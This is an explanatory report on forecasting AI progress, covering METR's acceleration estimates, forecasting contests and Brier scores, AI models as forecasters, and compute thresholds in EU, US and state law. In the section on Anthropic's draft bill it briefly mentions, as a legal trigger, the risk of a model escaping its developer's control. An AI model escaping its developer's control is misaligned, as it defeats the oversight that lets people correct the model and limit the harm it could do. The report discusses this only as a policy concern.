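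Another break may already have begun. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's investigation of how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. METR's main conclusion is that abilities have recently advanced about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR thinks that AI doing AI research probably caused most of the increase. If so, better models help to produce the next ones sooner, and a straight line through past records will be too low, although limits on chips and power would slow progress. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore cannot check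 the estimate properly.

### Extrapolating to 2030

Epoch AI's report *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, tries to justify extrapolating AI progress to 2030 by checking whether developers could get the inputs they would need. Epoch AI says the researchers estimated those needs by extending existing trends in training compute, power and data, then examined possible bottlenecks and judged each one surmountable. Finally, they extrapolated performance in software engineering, mathematics, molecular biology and weather prediction.

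Checking whether the inputs can keep growing is better than just extending a line of scores, because that growth is the main assumption behind a date trend. The check can show that continued growth is possible, but not that companies will pay for it, and it is much better at finding obstacles than at anticipating breakthroughs.

The forecast for mathematics already looks too cautious. *AI in 2030* predicted that by the end of the decade AI would help mathematicians turn proof sketches into formal proofs, which a computer can check line by line. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that its new models had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

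### Benchmark trends and real work

An accurate forecast of a model's benchmark score does not settle what the model can do at work. In November 2026, Hong tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

This was one organisation's trial, and work that falls just short of an employee's standard could still save a lot of time. But the result fits METR's finding that agents did worse on messier tasks. METR also found that agents' performance dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests, since a program may pass every test and still need a day of corrections before anyone would use it.

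Despite the gap, models could be improving at real work just as quickly, from a lower starting point. METR found similar exponential trends in several other domains, although the time horizons at any given date were very different. A single trial cannot show a trend, so to forecast when models will meet its standard, Epoch AI would have to repeat the trial with later models and grade the results the same way.

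## Expert judgement, forecasting contests and AI forecasters

Some events can't be forecast by extending a trend. Before an AI system solved a famous open problem in mathematics, there was no series of scores from which to predict when that would happen. There is also no trend that shows whether a developer will change its training methods next year or withhold its best model from release. Forecasters of such events have to weigh news, arguments and their knowledge of the field, and turn them into a probability. They also need judgement to decide whether an existing trend will last.

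Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, reasoned this way in July 2022, when the best score on the MATH benchmark was just over 50%. He listed changes that might raise the score within a year and estimated the effect of each. He expected a larger model to add about 6 points, for example, and could easily imagine a total gain of 14 points. The actual gain was 18 points, to 69.6%. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) concluded that he had identified most of the causes but had forgotten that larger models usually also train on more text. His final forecast, which also drew on the overall trend, was slightly too high.

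### Surveys, contests and the Brier score

A survey records opinions, so it can cover events decades away. In a forecasting contest, every question has a deadline and a rule for deciding the answer, and the organisers score each forecast afterwards, so the questions have to be about things people will know fairly soon.

People may answer more carefully when they know they will be scored. In 2022, Steinhardt thought, mostly from informal conversations, that machine learning researchers were even worse than professional forecasters at predicting benchmark scores. A year later, experts who had registered formal forecasts seemed to be doing better than the professional forecasters. He attributes this to the extra effort and the small cash incentives, but adds that experts who agree to register a forecast may know more to begin with.

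The usual way to score a probability p is the Brier score, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (p − outcome)²

Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. In 2022, a group of superforecasters (people with an excellent record in earlier contests) gave a 2.3% probability to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, by July 2025. AI did reach it that month, so the score for this forecast is

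(0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.95.

AI experts in the same tournament gave 8.6%, which scores 0.84. If AI had failed, the two scores would have been 0.0005 and 0.007.

The rule gives forecasters no reason to exaggerate. If they believe the probability is q but state p, the score they should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is lowest when p = q. One bad score is weak evidence against a forecaster, because events with a 2.3% chance do happen about once in 43 tries. A fair judgement needs many questions, preferably ones that do not all depend on the same development.

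### Forecasts beside outcomes

In Steinhardt's contest, which began in August 2021, professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the best scores on four benchmarks for each June from 2022 to 2025. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool. The forecasters expected the best MATH score to rise from 6.9% to 12.7% in the first year. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that it reached 50.3%, a result released on the day of the deadline. The best MMLU score was also far outside the range they had thought likely. Progress was somewhat faster than they expected on a video benchmark and somewhat slower on resisting deliberately misleading images.

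Hypermind's website limited how wide a range forecasters could enter, which may explain part of their miss on MMLU. The limit doesn't explain the miss on MATH, because Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record that Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast, used software without it and still gave only about a one-in-four chance that the MATH record would be above 50.3% in 2026.

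The olympiad forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the 38 questions with known answers. Four of these questions concerned AI tests: the olympiad, MATH, MMLU and a reading test called QuALITY. Superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and AI experts gave 24.6%.

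Over all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and nuclear weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much better than a typical individual's, but it still did not beat the trend rule. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that after four months of debate neither side had changed the other's views on the long-run dangers much.

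AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, runs a yearly AI forecasting survey and later checks the answers. The 2025 edition had 421 participants, most of them fairly junior, with some experience in AI. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the participants' median forecasts were close on most benchmarks. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was still open, which helped the forecasts for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* notes that o3's score of 24% was already above the median end-of-2025 forecast of those who had answered before the announcement. The 2026 edition cannot be scored until the year is over.

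The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. In April and May 2026, it asked them to forecast the longest 80% time horizon that METR would have measured by the end of the year.

| Question | Forecasters | Median or group forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | Hypermind, 2021 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
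| MMLU, June 2022 | Hypermind, 2021 | 57.1% | 68% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2022 tournament | 2.3% (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | Happened |
| RE-Bench, end of 2025 | AI Digest | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | AI Digest | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, end of 2025 | AI Digest | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks), end of 2025 | AI Digest | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | AI Digest | 40% | 40.7% |
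| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | AI Digest | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | LEAP experts | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the record stood at 1.5 hours when the LEAP survey opened on 20 April, and that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already close to the 3.4 hours the experts forecast for the end of December. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between 20 April and the end of December would mean one doubling about every 216 days, which is slower than even METR's long-run trend for the 50% horizon and less than half as fast as its trend since 2024. The forecast therefore implied that the recent speed-up would not last.

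AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise the official risk level of its models in several areas during 2025. The median participant gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier scores were 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, and their average of 0.26 is about what answering 50% each time would have scored. The same group had predicted benchmark scores well, but three questions are too few to draw much from.

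### Errors that are mostly too low

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a LEAP panellist who had argued in early 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, reviewed 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd (2026) found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts had been somewhat closer. His own forecast for FrontierMath was more optimistic than most, at 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The actual record was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

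Forecasts were furthest off in research mathematics, where AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. LEAP's experts gave a 20% chance that AI would solve or help to solve a Millennium problem by 2030, according to AIGazine's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030*, and Todd gave 7% by the end of 2027.

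Even forecasters with very good records have underestimated AI progress. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who came third in AI Digest's 2025 survey, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year. Cotra had already raised that figure a little to allow for faster progress, but by early March it looked clearly too low, according to Cotra's blog post *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

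Some forecasts of AI progress have been too high. AI Digest's participants overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, and Steinhardt slightly overestimated progress on MATH in the contest's second year. Todd cites an assessment that events have moved at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress that some forecasters published in 2025. He also thinks the heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic. General pessimism about technology can't explain why forecasters usually underestimate AI progress, because those in the 2022 tournament expected too much progress in clean hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air.

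Todd offers two explanations for his errors. He often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024, but progress stayed on the faster one. He also misread low scores. On an S-shaped curve, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a tiny gain on a hard benchmark can mean a large one is close.

This record is less one-sided than it looks from the number of misses. MATH, the olympiad, FrontierMath and the Millennium problems all concern mathematics, so the errors are related. A forecaster who raised every forecast to correct for them would have done worse on SWE-bench Verified, and probably on questions about the wider economy, where Todd and most other forecasters rightly expected no large effect on employment or GDP yet.

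Forecasters might do better on inputs such as compute, since companies order chips and build data centres well before they use them, but the contests provide almost no evidence on this. Steinhardt's contest included two questions about how much compute countries and organisations would use, but he left them out of his published scoring. Kumar and Manning's forecast of the number of large models has held up so far, but it was a statistical projection. Revenue, which pays for compute, is the closest thing to an input in the table, and the median forecast for it was too low by almost half.

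### Will anyone train a model with 10²⁷ FLOP?

One open question does concern an input, training compute. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asks for the probability that a model will have been trained with at least 10²⁷ FLOP before 1 June 2027, with separate answers for American and other organisations. That is about twice the compute of Grok 4, still the largest run on public record. On the fivefold-a-year trend, a run would have passed this threshold around December 2025.

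The rules rely first on what the developer states. If it states nothing, the organisers wait for an estimate from Epoch AI, and they accept that estimate however uncertain Epoch AI considers it. A "speculative" estimate of exactly 10²⁷ has a 90% interval from about 3 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁸, so the answer could easily be wrong. The two published figures for GPT-4.5, 6.4 × 10²⁵ and 4 × 10²⁷, are on opposite sides of the line. (GPT-4.5 itself is too old to count.)

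A model must also have a publication date before the deadline, so one that a company trained and kept for its own use would probably not count. A forecaster therefore has to estimate more than the growth of computing power:

P(yes) ≈ P(someone trains and publishes such a model) × P(the record puts it above 10²⁷, if they do)

For example, a forecaster who was 90% sure of the first part and 60% sure of the second should answer 54%. A forecaster could therefore be nearly certain about the hardware and still give the whole question close to even odds.

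### Patel and Erdil

The results in mathematics changed some people's views of AI as a whole. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. A major reason for the change was AI's rapid progress in mathematics. Patel had previously said, in a line that Epoch AI quotes, that models were becoming impressive as fast as the optimists predicted but useful only as fast as the sceptics did.

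Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, expects full automation to take longer. In a debate that Patel published on 27 November as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would speed up its own development enough to surpass every human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. Epoch AI's review of the 2025 survey uses Erdil as an example of how someone can hold such a view without expecting slow progress on benchmarks, since he puts less weight on benchmark scores as a measure of how close AI is to doing people's jobs. Erdil had earlier argued for timelines of several decades, so 2040 may be a move towards Patel's view, unless he was answering a different question.

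Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether success in mathematics will carry over to other work. Mathematics has the advantage that a computer can check a formal proof. Results in AI research can partly be checked this way too, since a training run produces a loss, but choosing which experiment to run takes judgement, where models are weaker. But many people also thought that original mathematics needed a kind of insight that models lacked. Todd had wrongly expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and making new discoveries.

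LEAP's experts were closer to Erdil in the spring, before the Millennium result. Their median was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, they expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance of it coming before 2039. The definition requires a system to outperform 90% of professionals at nearly all the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour. None of these dates can be scored soon. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with views about long-term risks, so a good record on next year's benchmarks may not help much in judging who is right about 2040.

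### AI models as forecasters

AI systems can now make judgement forecasts themselves. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* quotes the statistician Nate Silver's guess that they would match the best human forecasters in 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen's guess of 1 to 2 years. Cowen's guess was much closer. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its test of real-world questions.

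That comparison has weaknesses. The superforecasters last made predictions for it in 2024, so the Forecasting Research Institute has to adjust statistically because the AI systems answered different questions. On questions taken from prediction markets, the institute has also given the AI systems the market's current forecast, a good starting point. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, called for a new contest.

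*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems in a more recent contest on the forecasting site Metaculus. The AI team finished 0.26 points per question behind, a gap far too small to distinguish from chance. It had been 20 points behind in the second quarter of 2025. Four professionals still ranked above every individual AI system.

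Zhao, Li and colleagues tested AI models on a subject closer to their own development. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, collected 682 real training runs of language models. They showed each forecaster the first 20% of a run, along with its settings, a description and some of the code, and asked it to predict the rest. They measured skill as

S = 1 − (forecast error / error from repeating the last value),

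averaged over many runs. Repeating the last value scores 0 and a perfect forecast scores 1.

On loss curves, the best AI model scored 0.66 and the best curve-fitting program 0.62. On the rewards that models earn in reinforcement learning, which are much noisier, the scores were 0.43 and 0.13. AI models could also use information that was not yet visible in the curve. Two models compared 36 pairs of runs, where the runs in each pair differed by a code change due to take effect later. After reading a description of the change, both models picked the run with the lower final loss in every pair.

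Forecasting the progress of AI research agents was much harder. These agents repeatedly revise a solution and keep the best version so far. For a single run, no forecaster did better across the eight main sources of data than assuming the score would stay at its last value. GPT-5.6 Sol scored −0.11, Claude Opus 5 −0.05 and the curve-fitting program −0.08, and none of these scores was distinguishable from zero. A full description of the task did not help Claude Opus 5, and it raised GPT-5.6 Sol's error by 27%. An agent's best score typically stays flat for a long time and then jumps, and the early part of the run contains few clues about when the jump will come. On runs that never improved again, the two AI models predicted a gain in more than 80% of their answers. Human forecasters, by contrast, have mostly underestimated AI progress.

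The models did better when Zhao and colleagues showed them all the runs on a task together. They could then rank tasks fairly well by how much the typical run still had to gain, with a correlation of 0.72 for GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 0.54 for the best conventional method. On ordinary training runs, adding three related runs to the prompt cut GPT-5.6 Sol's error in predicting loss curves by 39%, while letting models run code and search the literature made little difference.

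This probably explains much of the contrast with ForecastBench and Metaculus. For questions about elections or prices, an AI system can quickly gather news, past frequencies and often other people's forecasts. Very little of that information exists for a single agent run, or for a model larger than any yet trained. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says nobody yet knows how well AI forecasters perform on some kinds of question, including conditional questions, which ask what would happen if something else happened. An example is what a developer's next model could do with ten times the compute.

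## Compute thresholds in law

Some precautions, such as protecting a model from theft, work best if they start during training. At that stage nobody can test the finished model, and a forecast of its abilities may be wrong. But a developer can estimate training compute in advance, so several governments have set compute thresholds, which are amounts of training compute above which legal duties apply.

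### The thresholds and their duties

The EU has two thresholds. The lower one, 10²³ FLOP, comes from the European Commission's guidelines on the EU's AI Act. A model above it normally counts as "general-purpose" if it can also generate text, speech, images or video. The threshold is only indicative, and a model that can only transcribe speech does not count. The Commission chose 10²³ FLOP because developers use roughly that much compute to train a billion-parameter model on a large amount of data, so the common billion-parameter definition of "large" has in effect entered European law. By 6ND, a model of that size would reach the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, give information to companies that build on them and have a copyright policy.

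The Act itself sets the higher threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm. The developer of such a model must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The developer can try to show that the model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on factors such as its training data and number of users. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) explains these rules.

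In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about training runs that used more than 10²⁶ operations, their security measures and the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. As of July 2024, no developer had officially reported a model above 10²⁶. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

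States then passed their own laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. According to the California Department of Technology, the law defines a "frontier developer" as one who trains such a model, and a "large frontier developer" as one who also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. The duties listed here for California and New York come from *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), and those for Illinois from *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

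| Rule | Threshold | Main duties | Who can change the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | 10²³ FLOP (indicative) | Documentation, information for other companies, copyright policy | The Commission, by changing its guidelines |
| EU, systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security | The Commission, by delegated act |
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for biological models | Reports on training, security and safety tests | The Secretary of Commerce |
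| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection | The state legislature, with yearly advice |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, with revenue above $500 million | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours | The state legislature |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Yearly independent audits from 2028 | The state legislature |

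The EU and California both count post-training compute toward their thresholds. Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pretraining, because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to a model's compute, and 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. They also point out that many companies fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so each would have to recalculate the total. The 1% figure predates reasoning models, whose developers rely much more on post-training, so a rule that ignored post-training today could miss a large and growing share of a model's compute.

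In California, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes a frontier developer only if it uses, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ operations itself. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

### The case for compute as a first filter

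Heim and Koessler argue that compute thresholds should be used only to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and that evaluations should then be used to decide which safeguards a developer needs. Environmental regulators do something similar. They first check whether a contaminant's concentration is above a set level, and carry out a full risk assessment only if it is.

Compute suits the first step for practical reasons. A developer can calculate it easily from the model's design and the amount of training data. Because a large run costs millions of dollars, the developer has to plan it and so knows the approximate total before training starts. Cloud companies can check how much computing a customer used without seeing the model or its training text. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold leaves out most universities and small companies.

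A developer also can't easily get under a compute threshold without making the model worse, at least with a fixed training method. A threshold based on a benchmark score would be easier to evade, since a developer could make a model do badly on that test while keeping its other abilities.

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is only a "very crude proxy" for risk. More compute tends to lower the loss, a lower loss tends to mean greater ability, and greater ability tends to mean more risk, but each of these links is loose. As an illustration, suppose each link had a correlation of 0.8 and nothing else connected compute to risk. The correlation between compute and risk would then be

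0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51.

They conclude that cruder measures should trigger milder consequences. A compute threshold can justify requiring a developer to report and test a model, but it is a poor reason to ban one.

The argument for compute thresholds is weaker for specialised models. Biology tools, such as programs that predict protein shapes, typically need about a hundredth as much compute as general-purpose models, and their abilities depend more on data quality. A threshold low enough to include them would apply to many more organisations. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether the US order's separate threshold for biology made sense.

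### Hooker's objections

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist then at the AI company Cohere, argued against these rules in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing quickly, and that compute thresholds rely on predicting which abilities will emerge at which scale more accurately than anyone can. She concludes that the thresholds, as governments have written them, are shortsighted and likely to fail.

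Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks the limited role of thresholds in these laws. If a threshold only triggers an investigation, it doesn't have to predict abilities accurately. They also expect the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust.

Later tests can clear harmless models above the threshold, which is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds include them. These tests don't help with dangerous models below the threshold, since nobody has to test those. Lowering the threshold would catch more of them, but it would also include many more harmless models.

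This gap has become more serious since 2024. Heim and Koessler thought post-training was unlikely to let a model match others with orders of magnitude more pretraining compute, but OpenAI's small reasoning models have since outscored the much larger GPT-4.5. Developers can also use distillation to stay below a threshold.

Lawmakers can extend a compute threshold to cover models distilled from larger ones. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of compute, as well as models distilled from them using more than $5 million of compute. But regulators can enforce a distillation clause only if they can find out where a model's training data came from, and the clause doesn't address models that get better by reasoning for longer.

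Compute is also harder to check from outside than advocates of thresholds suggest. A cloud company can report how much compute its customers use, but some leading developers run their own data centres. Erben and colleagues discuss comparing a developer's hardware records with a compute estimate based on the model's parameters and training data. To detect training runs that developers don't declare, they consider protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters.

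### The EU's slow revision

In 2024, Heim and Koessler described models between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP as the frontier, and only a handful of models were above the EU threshold. Dozens are now above it, and the largest known training run has reached 50 times the threshold. Heim and Koessler called a threshold below the frontier "a very cautious approach". The EU threshold is now below the frontier because training runs have grown, although nobody decided to make the rule stricter.

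*EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany have pushed the Commission to raise the threshold and ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported revising the threshold and giving developers a way to contest the classification. The Act already contains such a procedure, but its practical value depends on how easy it is to use.

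The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, which amends details of an EU law without passing a new one. It planned to brief member states in September 2025. But by February 2026 it had moved the criteria for designating systemic-risk models down its list of priorities, according to an internal document described in Bertuzzi's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026). Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update in April, four months before the rules on general-purpose models became enforceable. It doesn't appear to have adopted a delegated act changing the threshold since then. One adopted in December 2026 would normally take effect in March 2027 at the earliest, because the European Parliament and the member states would have three months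 to object.

It is unclear whether the threshold should rise or fall. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler read this as a moving standard, which is a reason to raise the threshold as the frontier advances. The Commission must also take account of algorithmic improvements, which are a reason to lower it, and of hardware efficiency. Better hardware makes a run of 10²⁵ FLOP cheaper without making the resulting model any more dangerous, so it mainly affects how many developers the rule covers.

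Erben and colleagues propose regular reviews of the threshold, with continuing assessments by regulators and expert groups. This would at least make the Commission decide at set times whether to keep it. They also want developers to notify the Commission when committing resources to pretraining, which would give regulators several months' warning of a long training run.

Early notice depends on an estimate of training compute, and Erben and colleagues ask the Commission to clarify how certain a developer must be that a model will exceed the threshold. With the 30% error that the Commission allows, a developer planning a run of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could end up at 1.04 × 10²⁵, just over the threshold of 10²⁵. A developer that waits until it is sure may have already completed most of the training.

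### California's yearly review

California requires a review every year, but the officials who carry it out cannot change the law. By 1 January 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must take into account:

- similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules, and it must align with a definition in federal law or regulation as far as that fits the purposes of SB 53;
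- the views of academics, companies, the open-source community and government bodies;
- whether developers can tell before training or release that the law will apply to them;
- how simple it is to determine who and what the law covers;
- whether people outside the company can verify the answer.

The last three favour compute over most of the alternatives because they resemble the advantages Heim and Koessler list. None of the five directly concerns how well a threshold corresponds to danger, although the Department must also consider scientific literature and technological developments.

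SB 53 also states that a "frontier model" should be one at the frontier of AI development, which suggests raising the 10²⁶ threshold as the largest training runs grow. To keep covering older models that are still dangerous, the legislature could leave the threshold at 10²⁶ for basic duties and add a higher one for duties that are expensive to meet.

The instruction to align with federal law has little effect for now, because the executive order is no longer in force and Congress has not passed a replacement. It would matter a great deal if Congress adopted a different threshold.

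### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the draft classifies models above 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier systems. This threshold is the same as the EU's higher one and a tenth of California's.

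The draft would require independent evaluators to assess these models. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, explains that the Commerce Department could also ask a federal court to block a model. The department would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

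Many safety advocates thought the bill was too weak. Hashim (2026) objects in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that evaluators would need no licence and that a court would find it hard to block a dangerous model. The bill would also override three state laws: SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Models between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP would come under American frontier rules for the first time, but larger models would no longer be subject to the state laws.

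David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, made the opposite complaint on 17 October. He wrote that some of the ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but that the draft would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his argument that compliance costs would hurt smaller developers most and give richer ones an advantage. The article puts the frontier at about 10²⁷ FLOP, 100 times the proposed threshold.

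The figure of 10²⁷ is plausible, since it is only about twice Grok 4's compute. Sacks also has a point about cost. Heim and Koessler estimated that a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs $7 million, assuming an H100 chip rents for $1.80 an hour. This implies the chips run at about 70% of their peak speed. At a more typical 40%, the run would cost about $13 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford. Computing power per dollar has doubled roughly every two years, so a fixed threshold would apply to smaller companies each year.

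A model far behind the frontier isn't necessarily safe, however. If efficiency improves by 2.5× a year, the pooled estimate, then a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2026 is equivalent to about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP with the methods of March 2023, when GPT-4 came out. That is roughly 15 times GPT-4's training compute. If regulators had good reason to examine GPT-4, they have at least as much reason to examine a new model at 10²⁵ FLOP, unless experience has shown that such models are harmless.

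Amodei had answered similar criticism in August, before the draft leaked. He pointed out that the rules Anthropic favours exempt companies below a certain level of revenue or spending (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei*). Such an exemption would address much of Sacks's concern about start-ups without raising the compute threshold.

Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part of its draft bill that overrides state laws. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, also said it was probably time to look again at "risk thresholds", in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He was referring to the amounts of death and damage that would justify blocking a model, not to the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold.

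Heim and Koessler argue that the compute threshold should also depend on the duties attached to it, with a higher threshold for stricter duties. Notifying the government about a model takes little work, so 10²⁵ could be reasonable for that duty even if it is too low for regular outside evaluations.

### Alternatives to a fixed amount of compute

| Criterion | When a developer knows it applies | What it includes | What it misses |
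|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute | Before training | All large runs, including those that produce weak models | Capable models trained with little compute |
| Compute relative to the largest run | Before training, if the regulator publishes the current figure | The largest runs of the time | New models that match an older frontier model with less compute |
| Developer's revenue | Usually before training | Large companies, whatever model they train | Rich start-ups with few sales |
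| Number of users | After release | Popular models, even weak ones | Dangerous models that are unreleased, stolen or rarely used |
| Tested capability | After training | Models of any size that do well on the tests | Abilities that the tests fail to reveal |

A relative threshold would meet Sacks's objection, because it would rise as the largest training runs grew. But somebody would have to know how much compute the largest run used. A company could keep the threshold low for everyone else by hiding its compute, or raise it by exaggerating, so a regulator would probably need confidential reports from the leading developers.

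Revenue is easy to check from company accounts, and it measures a developer's ability to pay for compliance better than compute does. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in start-ups and so has an interest in exempting them, argues for revenue thresholds in *To help AI startups compete, use revenue-based thresholds*. But revenue doesn't show what a model can do, and a company with billions from investors can train a frontier model before it sells anything. California's test also uses the previous year's revenue, so a company whose revenue grew from $100 million in 2026 to $1 billion in 2027 would not count as large until 2028.

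Some harms grow with the number of people who use a model. Fernandez Llorca, Noroozian and Gomez (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, give the example of a biased model, which can do widespread damage if many people rely on it, even if it is far from the frontier. They define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model, and propose that developers above a certain size report it. EU law already places extra duties on online platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. For AI models, the AI Act mentions 10,000 registered business users as a sign of high impact on the market.

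Counting users is harder for a model than for a website. Many people use a model through another company's app, so the model's developer may not know how many users it has. If the developer has published the model's parameters, anyone can run a copy without informing the developer. A user count also comes too late to address theft of the model during training, or harm it causes inside the company before release.

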